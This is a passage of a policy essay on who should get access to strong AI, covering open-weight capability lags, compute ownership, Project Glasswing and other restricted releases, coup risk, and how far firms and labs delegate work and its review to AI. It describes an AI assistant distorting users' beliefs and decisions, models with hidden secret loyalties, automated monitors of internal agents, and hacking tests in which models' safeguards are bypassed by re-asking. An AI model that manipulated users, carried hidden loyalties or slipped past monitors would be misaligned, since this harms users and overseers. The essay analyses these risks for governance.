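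AISI's July study tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. The short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on this attack than a Claude model released seven months before it, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months understates its lag. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

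Open-weight models were also much cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again.

AISI warns that the July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later evidence is mixed. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was where the closed models had been six to seven months earlier, around when Mythos Preview came out.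 The estimate therefore doesn't show whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview.

### Who owns the hardware and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone had about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and they exclude chips smuggled into China.

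Cloud companies rent out much of their hardware, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing power five leading American developers had available in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Estimated H100 equivalents | Likely range |
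| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses 16 million as its reference figure for all the AI compute running in the world at the time. That would give the five developers a little under 40%, and OpenAI alone about 11%. No single developer was close to the half needed to seize power under the simple rule in the section on models. But a plot inside one country would only have to outmatch what that country's other institutions could run.

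The shares for 2026 may well be higher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's total tripled. It calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, since the two companies would have to keep finding money and chips.

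OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its rival xAI. Renting gives some protection against a coup by a laboratory's executives, because the owner of the hardware could turn it off, but only if the owner notices the coup and would lose from it. Google is the least restrained in this way because it owns its chips, trains its own leading models and rents hardware to Anthropic.

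### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried out trusted access on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it gave technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

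In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic consulted its existing partners, the security industry and the US government, but ran the programme and set the terms itself.

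The head start seems to have helped defenders find flaws. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws that month, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes more time than finding them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Published fixes can therefore help attackers in the days before users install them.

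A competitor caught up in about two weeks, at least on one test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found it to be the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish. This doesn't make the two models equal in everything, but Anthropic could not prevent the public from getting a similar model by withholding its own. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

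On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and the more restricted Fable 5 to the public, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that these were more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

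By late November, organisations could apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. The safeguards seem to make little difference to ordinary users, since Anthropic reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and the restricted-access version 75.3%.

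### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI restricted hacking features for a similar reason. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided to restrict these features.

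In a comparison Anthropic had published by late November, the public Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on every test outside hacking and biology where both had a score. If that comparison is fair, a rival caught up with Astra in under three months. On a hacking test, the same table lists 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but the two models were tested on different tasks, so the scores don't show which is better at hacking.

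Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today. This case is less informative because Anthropic's November comparison covers another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, but has no score for Argon, so it can't be used to date when rivals had caught up.

### What the restrictions mean for a coup

Most of these restrictions concern hacking and biology, which fits Forethought's advice on which capabilities to share. The restriction on Mythos Preview was broader. Anthropic withheld the whole model because of its hacking ability, so the public also went without its other skills for about two months, until Fable 5 came out. If a model with superhuman political skill were restricted in the same way, its approved users could gain a political advantage.

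Glasswing's criteria for choosing partners suit the defence of software, and better-defended software makes it harder for a small group to cause confusion with a cyberattack. But the criteria aren't designed to meet Forethought's goal of giving rival centres of power equal access. The named launch partners include three of the five largest owners of AI compute but no legislature, court or news organisation.

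The June order is better evidence for Forethought's worry about who draws up the list. Officials in one branch of government cut off a leading model everywhere, then decided which institutions got it back first. There is no sign that the government was trying to gain power at home, and access returned within three weeks, but a president preparing a coup could use the same power to favour his supporters. He could not withdraw an open-weight model people had already downloaded, so even one seven months behind the leading models would be useful to his opponents.

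### Unreleased models and private copies

The lags above compare only released models, but the most dangerous advantage may be in unreleased ones. Epoch AI's table of leading models lists a Google DeepMind system as unreleased, with no score on the index. Delays before and after release also add up. If a company holds a model back for four months, as OpenAI did with o3, and open-weight models trail its release by another four, people who rely on open-weight models are about eight months behind the company's staff.

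The lead in released models changes hands often, which is some evidence that no company has a large secret advantage. A company that is far ahead has a commercial reason to release its model, and rivals that match each release within weeks are unlikely to be years behind in private. But companies have less reason to release their best models if they can earn enough from approved customers, or if AI starts to speed up its own development and the best model becomes more valuable for research than for sale. A government project might have no commercial reason to release anything.

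The compute estimates are similarly incomplete because they cover a whole company and don't show how much hardware one executive can use without anyone noticing. In Davidson's scenario, a company head secretly takes 1% of the compute, which for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 17,000 H100 equivalents. A legislator with a subscription to the same model could not use anywhere near that much.

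To settle the question, researchers would need to know when each important model first reached its final ability inside the company, and when employees, approved users and the public got it. If internal models stayed only a few months ahead of released ones while rivals kept pace, exclusive access would be a modest danger for now. If that lead lengthened while the lag between released models stayed short, the danger would be growing and no public index could detect it. Independent auditors would have to test the internal versions without safeguards.

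Researchers would also need the compute records that Forethought wants companies to report, and full lists of the organisations that companies and governments have approved or refused for trusted access. Companies already hold most of these records. The compute records would be most useful for studying a secret build-up of weapons, and the lists for studying attempts by a leader to disarm his political opponents.

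## How much people and firms have handed over to AI

Anyone who can pay can already use strong AI, so researchers can measure how much people delegate to it. The best records cover software development and private conversations with chatbots. For most other kinds of work, researchers have only surveys.

### Decisions people take to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

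They looked for situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't really believe that, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

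A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, "moderate" meant that a user regularly handed over significant but isolated decisions, and "severe" meant that a user handed over many decisions across different areas of life. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale.

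| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements, or for distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
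| Moderate or severe potential, healthcare or society and culture | About 5% each |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Users delegated most clearly in the cases about actions. Some asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next instruction. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and could detect regret only if the user came back to express it in the same conversation. The results also cover only one company's assistant.

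Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though they stayed below 10%. People were bringing more personal matters to Claude, but the rate also rose within those topics. Two new Claude models came out at about that time, yet the increase took months, and the researchers could not determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for people to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

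Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who had adopted distorted beliefs were also more positive than average, apparently because they had not noticed the distortion. Users who showed signs of acting against their own values were much less positive. In Oberman's model, the adviser has to give up some approval at first to build dependence. These ratings suggest that a real assistant may not have to, but the evidence is weak because we don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

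A developer that trained its AI to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much, so the model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

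### Personal reliance and loss of influence

Situational disempowerment affects one person in one situation, while gradual disempowerment happens as institutions stop needing people. Either can happen without the other. Someone who sends a breakup message written by a chatbot may regret it, but she keeps her job and her vote. An accountant whose firm has replaced him with AI has lost influence over the economy, but he is not situationally disempowered if he understands what happened and responds in line with his values.

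The measure is least sensitive in software development, where firms have delegated most. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total and had one of the lowest rates, and the screening step removed purely technical exchanges. A low rate in this study is weak evidence about whether AI is replacing people at work.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two might connect. People will probably have to compete with people who work with AI before they have to compete with AI that works alone. If teams of people and AI let an assistant's values shape what they write and decide, and still win because they are faster, the economy and culture could drift away from human values even though humans are nominally doing the work. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require following teams over time.

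In its Economic Index of January 2026, Anthropic reported that in just over half of consumer conversations, the user was learning, getting feedback or improving a piece of work with Claude. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software, by contrast, mostly had it complete tasks automatically. Evidence about firms is therefore more relevant to gradual disempowerment than evidence about chatbot users.

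### Most firms have delegated little

In November 2025, about 50% of American adults said they used generative AI outside work and about 41% of workers said they used it for their jobs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Only about 18% of firms were using AI at the time. That figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey, in which the share ranged from 17% to 20% from December to May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the same months, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

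Part of the gap between workers' and firms' rates of AI use comes from how the Census Bureau counts firms. Its headline rate counts a three-person shop and a multinational equally. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the rate rises from 18% to 32% when larger employers count for more. Workers may also use a chatbot without their employer reporting it. Older figures are hard to compare with current ones, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function.

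Firms can also use AI without delegating much to it. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms with AI used it only to assist with tasks, and that 57% used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT. Among the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These figures may be unreliable because about 90% of the sampled businesses did not respond, and a manager who says that AI "assists" may not know whether employees still check its work.

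Larger companies are adopting AI agents faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and only 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common function, compared with 3% in manufacturing.

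Small companies could buy much the same models as large ones, so access alone doesn't explain why large companies pulled ahead. It also doesn't explain why firms in information, finance and professional services use AI most while manufacturers, retailers and wholesalers lag. Competition alone doesn't seem to explain this gap between industries either, since retailers also compete hard with each other. A likelier reason is that today's AI is better at office work than at stocking shelves, though neither survey tests this.

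### A company that told its programmers to use AI

Programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. This leaves a record of who did the work and who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them.

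The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the whole period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed as a control group. Output barely changed when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, until it had roughly doubled after nine months. The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates of the average gain from adopting AI ranging from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The typical pull request got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach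 the target.

The company then had more code than people could check. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a written comment, and the share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than comparable ones to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected all code.

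Staff handed over much of the writing of code and then much of the checking. They checked less because they ran short of time, as the opposition's lawyers do in the earlier example of the president's orders, and the company never announced the change. The number of changes that developers later reversed did not rise in proportion, so no sudden drop in quality warned managers, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses slower kinds of damage. They also consider the company a near-ideal setting for AI, so their results are closer to an upper limit than an average.

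*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers far more organisations, 224 that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, at least 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. But this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The review rate was lowest for accounts that submit huge numbers of pull requests. It fell below 30%, but was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these AI tools were in use. A small number of prolific accounts therefore seems to explain most of the gap, and programmers in general don't seem to have stopped checking AI's code.

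### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

AI laboratories get the strongest models first and compete intensely, so their use of AI may show what other firms will do later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

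Anthropic produced these figures itself, with Claude's help. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude overestimates its own role, the index will be too high.

Anthropic has delegated most of the supervision as well. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Staff may also read the agents' output, but they can see very little of how the agents produced it. In June, Anthropic said that human code review was holding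 its programmers back, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The testing organisation METR has had unusual access to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey about AI use was weak evidence, partly because few people took part and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In the autumn, METR examined internal data and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily verify this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up.

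Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to his summary, one of METR's conclusions is that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. This is compatible with a figure of 26%, since an AI system can lead many routine tasks while people still choose what to build. The public knows no more about how other laboratories work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

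### Access, pressure and capability

Delegation to AI might grow because more people get access to it, because employers or rivals push them to use it, because the models improve, or because people become familiar with it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told reporters in September 2025 that he did not know whether automated use of Claude had risen because of new abilities or because people were "becoming more willing to delegate" (Claims Journal, 2025).

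| Evidence | What it helps to settle | What it cannot separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues' feedback data | A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the trend | Better models, growing trust and a different mix of users |
| Firm surveys by the Census Bureau and McKinsey | Most firms use AI little or not at all, even though they could buy it | How useful AI is to a firm, what the firm can afford and how hard it has to compete |
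| He and colleagues' company | Output follows each developer's own use more than the date of the mandate | Practice, better models and pressure from the employer |
| Anthropic's index | Delegation can grow quickly without wider access | Better models, habit and competition with other laboratories |

Anthropic's staff already had the company's strongest models in February, so something other than wider access must have raised the index by August. To isolate the effect of better models, he and colleagues checked whether output jumped after three major releases. It did, but it jumped just as much after a fake release date they had added as a test, so they could not separate the models' effect from the general growth in AI use. The mandate applied to everyone at once, so there was no similar group of developers without one to compare against.

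Employer pressure to use AI is not the same as pressure from rivals, since a manager can demand more AI use in a company with no competitors, or leave the decision to staff despite strong competition. These studies show that access often comes without much delegation, and that delegation can be extensive once AI is good at a job. But none of them varies the number of rivals who have AI, so they neither support nor refute the claim that wide access speeds up delegation by strengthening competition.

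### A study that could separate them

He and colleagues call for studies of several firms, or of firms that introduce AI at different times. To test the effect of competition, researchers could compare sectors that have equal access to AI but different numbers of competing firms. But sectors also differ in how much of their work AI can do, so a sector with more competitors might delegate more because its tasks suit AI.

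Comparing local markets within one trade would avoid most of that problem. Veterinary practices do similar work everywhere, and a town may have one practice or six. Every practice can buy the same AI to answer clients, interpret test results and draft treatment plans. Researchers would record how many of those plans go out without a vet reading them, because a practice can use AI without delegating much to it. They would have to compare practices of similar size, because larger firms adopt AI more often anyway. They would also need towns with one, two and three practices, because the contest model predicts the biggest jump in delegation when a second rival arrives.

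A randomized trial would be better still. A supplier could offer a new AI service to just one practice per town in some randomly chosen towns, and to every practice in the others. Researchers could then compare practices whose rivals also have the AI with practices whose rivals don't. If practices leave more plans unread when their rivals have the AI too, wide access itself adds pressure to delegate. If they delegate equally, either rivals make little difference or the trial was too short for clients to switch. The supplier could later upgrade a random half of the towns to a better model to measure the effect of capability separately.

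Rivalry between governments would be much harder to study, because nobody can assign strong AI to armies at random and there are few large powers to compare. Researchers would have to use records of which military and administrative decisions still require a person's approval, and check whether a government drops that requirement after a rival does.

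## Whether any allocation of access lowers both risks

Nobody has yet run such studies, so governments and companies have to decide who gets strong AI without knowing how much each extra holder adds to delegation. The table compares six arrangements by their effects on the three risk factors for coups, on the pressure to delegate, and on misuse. Misuse here means harm by people who hold no office, such as a terrorist who gets AI's help with a weapon. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of these effects.

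| Who has strong AI | Exclusive access | Secret loyalties | Singular loyalty | Pressure to delegate | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One controlled project | Its leaders have it | Hard to find, since no outsider has comparable AI | Easier to impose | No race between developers at home, but customers and countries still compete | Lowest |
| A few rival developers | Low while they stay close | Rivals can audit each other | Little effect | Developers race, and customers compete as before | Low to moderate |
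| Everyone, through hosted services | Low if owners release their best models and keep the service running | Users may find crude ones, but a hidden one reaches everybody | Little effect | High among firms and campaigns | Moderate, since the supplier can monitor use |
| Everyone, through open weights | Low, though users lag behind and need hardware | Researchers can study the model | Little effect | High, and hard to reduce later | Highest |
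| Approved defenders | Depends on who writes the list | Little effect unless the list includes auditors | Little effect | Low | Low while the head start lasts |
| Courts, legislatures, auditors and the press | Low in a political takeover | Easier to find if auditors see training records | They can object before an army deploys it | Low while people check the results | Low |

The arrangement in the last row comes closest to lowering both risks. It strengthens institutions that mostly check other people's decisions and don't compete for customers or territory, so it adds no pressure to automate. But it doesn't reduce the existing pressure either, because firms and armies could still automate as freely as before. Under all six arrangements, a head of state could still try to make the army's robots obey him personally.

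### One project or several

80,000 Hours wants to spread power, but it also sets out the case for concentrating it. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. A country that held all the power would have no rival great power to fight. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, far fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. This case concerns AI escaping control, war and misuse, but it seems to extend to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for much of that too.

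80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and better technical safeguards could manage the same risks without a monopoly. It adds that the struggle to become the sole winner could itself be dangerous, because it raises the stakes and gives everyone more reason to take risks. It also points out that some measures help against several risks at once. An audit for hidden goals, for example, can catch both a human plotter and an AI with its own aims. Still, 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentration would make the other risks better or worse overall.

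The reply about the struggle for a monopoly is probably the most important for the next few years. Nobody has a monopoly on strong AI now, so anyone who wanted one would have to win it against powerful competitors.

A monopoly would also reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment less than the argument suggests, because the firms that bought the project's AI would still compete with each other. The real advantage of a single supplier is that the project's managers could refuse to sell AI for some purposes, but everyone else would have to rely on their goodwill.

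Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, discussed a middle course in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She is sceptical of a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project and worries about international bodies that would merge all AI development into one institution. She prefers something like Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under that model, an international body would set the rules and hire several competing developers to build the AI.

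A body run by several governments that contracts with multiple AI developers could help with both risks. The developers would stay separate enough to audit each other, and the contracts could limit how fast they worked or what they sold. The governments would hold a great deal of power, but one plotting a coup would need the cooperation of other governments and of more than one developer.

### Forcing AI to spread

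Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants governments to compel companies to share technology. In his essay *Balance of power* (2025), he argues that large organisations used to lose their lead partly because their knowledge leaked out, whereas companies can now sell products that people use but cannot alter or control. Buterin therefore favours mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that force control of a technology to spread along with its use. His examples include the European Union's common charging port and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, since people who change jobs take know-how with them. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are.

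The argument for requiring companies to share access to their AI is that those with the biggest lead have the least reason to share it, so voluntary release could fail just when exclusive access becomes dangerous.

How much mandatory diffusion would add to disempowerment depends on what companies have to share. If they had to publish their weights, many more firms and governments could run strong AI without supervision, which would increase the pressure to delegate and the risk of misuse. Buterin hopes that faster progress on defensive technology would contain the misuse. Greenblatt's proposal to let customers adapt hosted models would add less pressure. Mandatory diffusion also needs to cover the government. If officials forced companies to share but exempted their own systems for national security reasons, the rule would weaken every potential coup plotter except the head of state.

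### The power to switch AI off

Hosted services and open weights can give people similar tools, but only a hosted service can be shut off centrally. Suppose a regulator finds that banks are letting AI reject loan applications that no employee has read. If the banks use a hosted service, the regulator could order the supplier to block that use for every customer at once until a person signs each rejection. If the banks ran open-weight models on their own machines, the regulator would have to inspect each bank.

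Hosted access therefore makes delegation easier to reverse. But a president preparing a coup could use the same switch against his opponents.

Keeping both hosted and open-weight models available reduces this conflict. Most firms would use the strongest hosted models, under whatever limits the law sets on delegation, and people would keep older open-weight models in case someone cut off the hosted service. A bank could still escape the limits by switching to an open-weight model, but it would have to accept worse performance. If open-weight models lag further behind, evading the limits means giving up more performance, but a president's opponents also have a weaker fallback.

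Misuse is the strongest argument against open weights. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that someone could use artificial general intelligence to coordinate large numbers of unwitting people towards a harmful end, such as a coup. They think security may justify limits on who can use such abilities, like those on dangerous biotechnology.

### AI for the institutions that check power

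Hadshar also told Qureshi that some small groups, such as journalists and the US Supreme Court, may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole. She expects that in 10 or 20 years events will move so fast, and AI will produce so much text, that these groups will need AI to choose what deserves their attention. She therefore wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the same frontier models as the executive.

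Such an arrangement would add little pressure to delegate to AI, because these institutions can usually take the time to check what their AI finds. A court can still fall behind the government it supervises, but it can order officials to wait, while a business can't make its competitors wait. A constitution could even suspend the most serious emergency orders until judges had time to read them.

Institutions that check the executive, such as courts, would need more than a subscription to an AI model. If the executive and a court used the same company's model, a secret loyalty in that model could mislead both, so the court should be able to compare answers from at least two developers. It would also need enough compute to examine large cases and some hardware that the executive could not turn off.

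Courts and newspapers could expose a president who was dismantling legal limits on his power, or stop an army from buying robots that obeyed one man. But they have no troops, so once such robots were in service, a judge's ruling would matter only if somebody with force was willing to carry it out.

### Two targets and one instrument

In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. For example, a central bank that controls only an interest rate can aim for a chosen level of inflation or a chosen exchange rate, but it can rarely hit both, because the interest rate that achieves one will achieve the other only by luck.

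Suppose the risk of a coup and the amount of delegation both depend only on how widely AI has spread. A government that chooses the spread to get the coup risk it wants then has to accept whatever amount of delegation comes with it.

A tax on delegation adds a second unknown. In the basic contest model, n equal rivals compete for a prize V, each unit of delegation costs c, and total delegation is V(n−1)/(cn). A tax of t per unit raises the cost to c + t, so the total becomes:

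V(n−1)/((c+t)n)

Suppose V and c are both 1, and the government wants to limit total delegation to 0.25. It needs a tax of 1 with two rivals, 1.67 with three and 2.6 with ten. The tax rises with each additional rival, but in this model it never has to exceed 3. The government can therefore allow enough rivals to make a coup difficult and then set the tax that keeps delegation at 0.25.

Tinbergen's rule concerns exact targets, but a government may only need to keep each risk below some ceiling. If society could tolerate delegation of 0.7 and three holders were enough to prevent a coup, the model's total of 0.67 would meet both conditions without a tax. Access also provides more than one instrument, because a government can give strong AI to auditors but not to police forces, or give the public a say in how a model behaves without creating a new competitor. These choices affect the two risks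 in different proportions.

Access policy alone probably cannot keep delegation to AI low. AI costs less than people and AI officials are obedient, and both are reasons to replace people no matter who else has AI. Access policy mainly determines how humans divide power among themselves. To keep humans in power, governments also need policies that limit delegation directly.

### Requiring several people to approve

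Governments could require several people to approve certain actions before AI carries them out. This would help against coups, because a plotter would have to win over everyone whose approval was required, and against gradual disempowerment, because people would still make the decisions.

Having several people review every order takes a lot of time. Suppose an agency's AI drafts 400 orders a week, and a person needs an hour to understand each one. If three people have to review every order, they need 1,200 hours a week, or 30 full-time reviewers. If the AI drafts 4,000 orders, the agency needs 300 reviewers, and it will be tempted to let a smaller team sign without reading. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined in much the same way when there was more code than the reviewers could handle.

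So this safeguard works best for a short list of decisions. A legislature could require human approval for the use of force against citizens, the dismissal of judges, changes to election rules, and changes to the instructions that government AI follows. These decisions are rare enough for people to consider properly, and a plotter would need to control them most. The reviewers would also need a workable alternative to the AI, because someone who has no other way to run the agency will seldom reject the AI's plan.

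### Keeping people in armies and police forces

Keeping human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, would reduce both risks, but competition between countries makes it hard to keep them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect commanders to conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and potentially cheaper. A commander who declined to use them might seem irresponsible.

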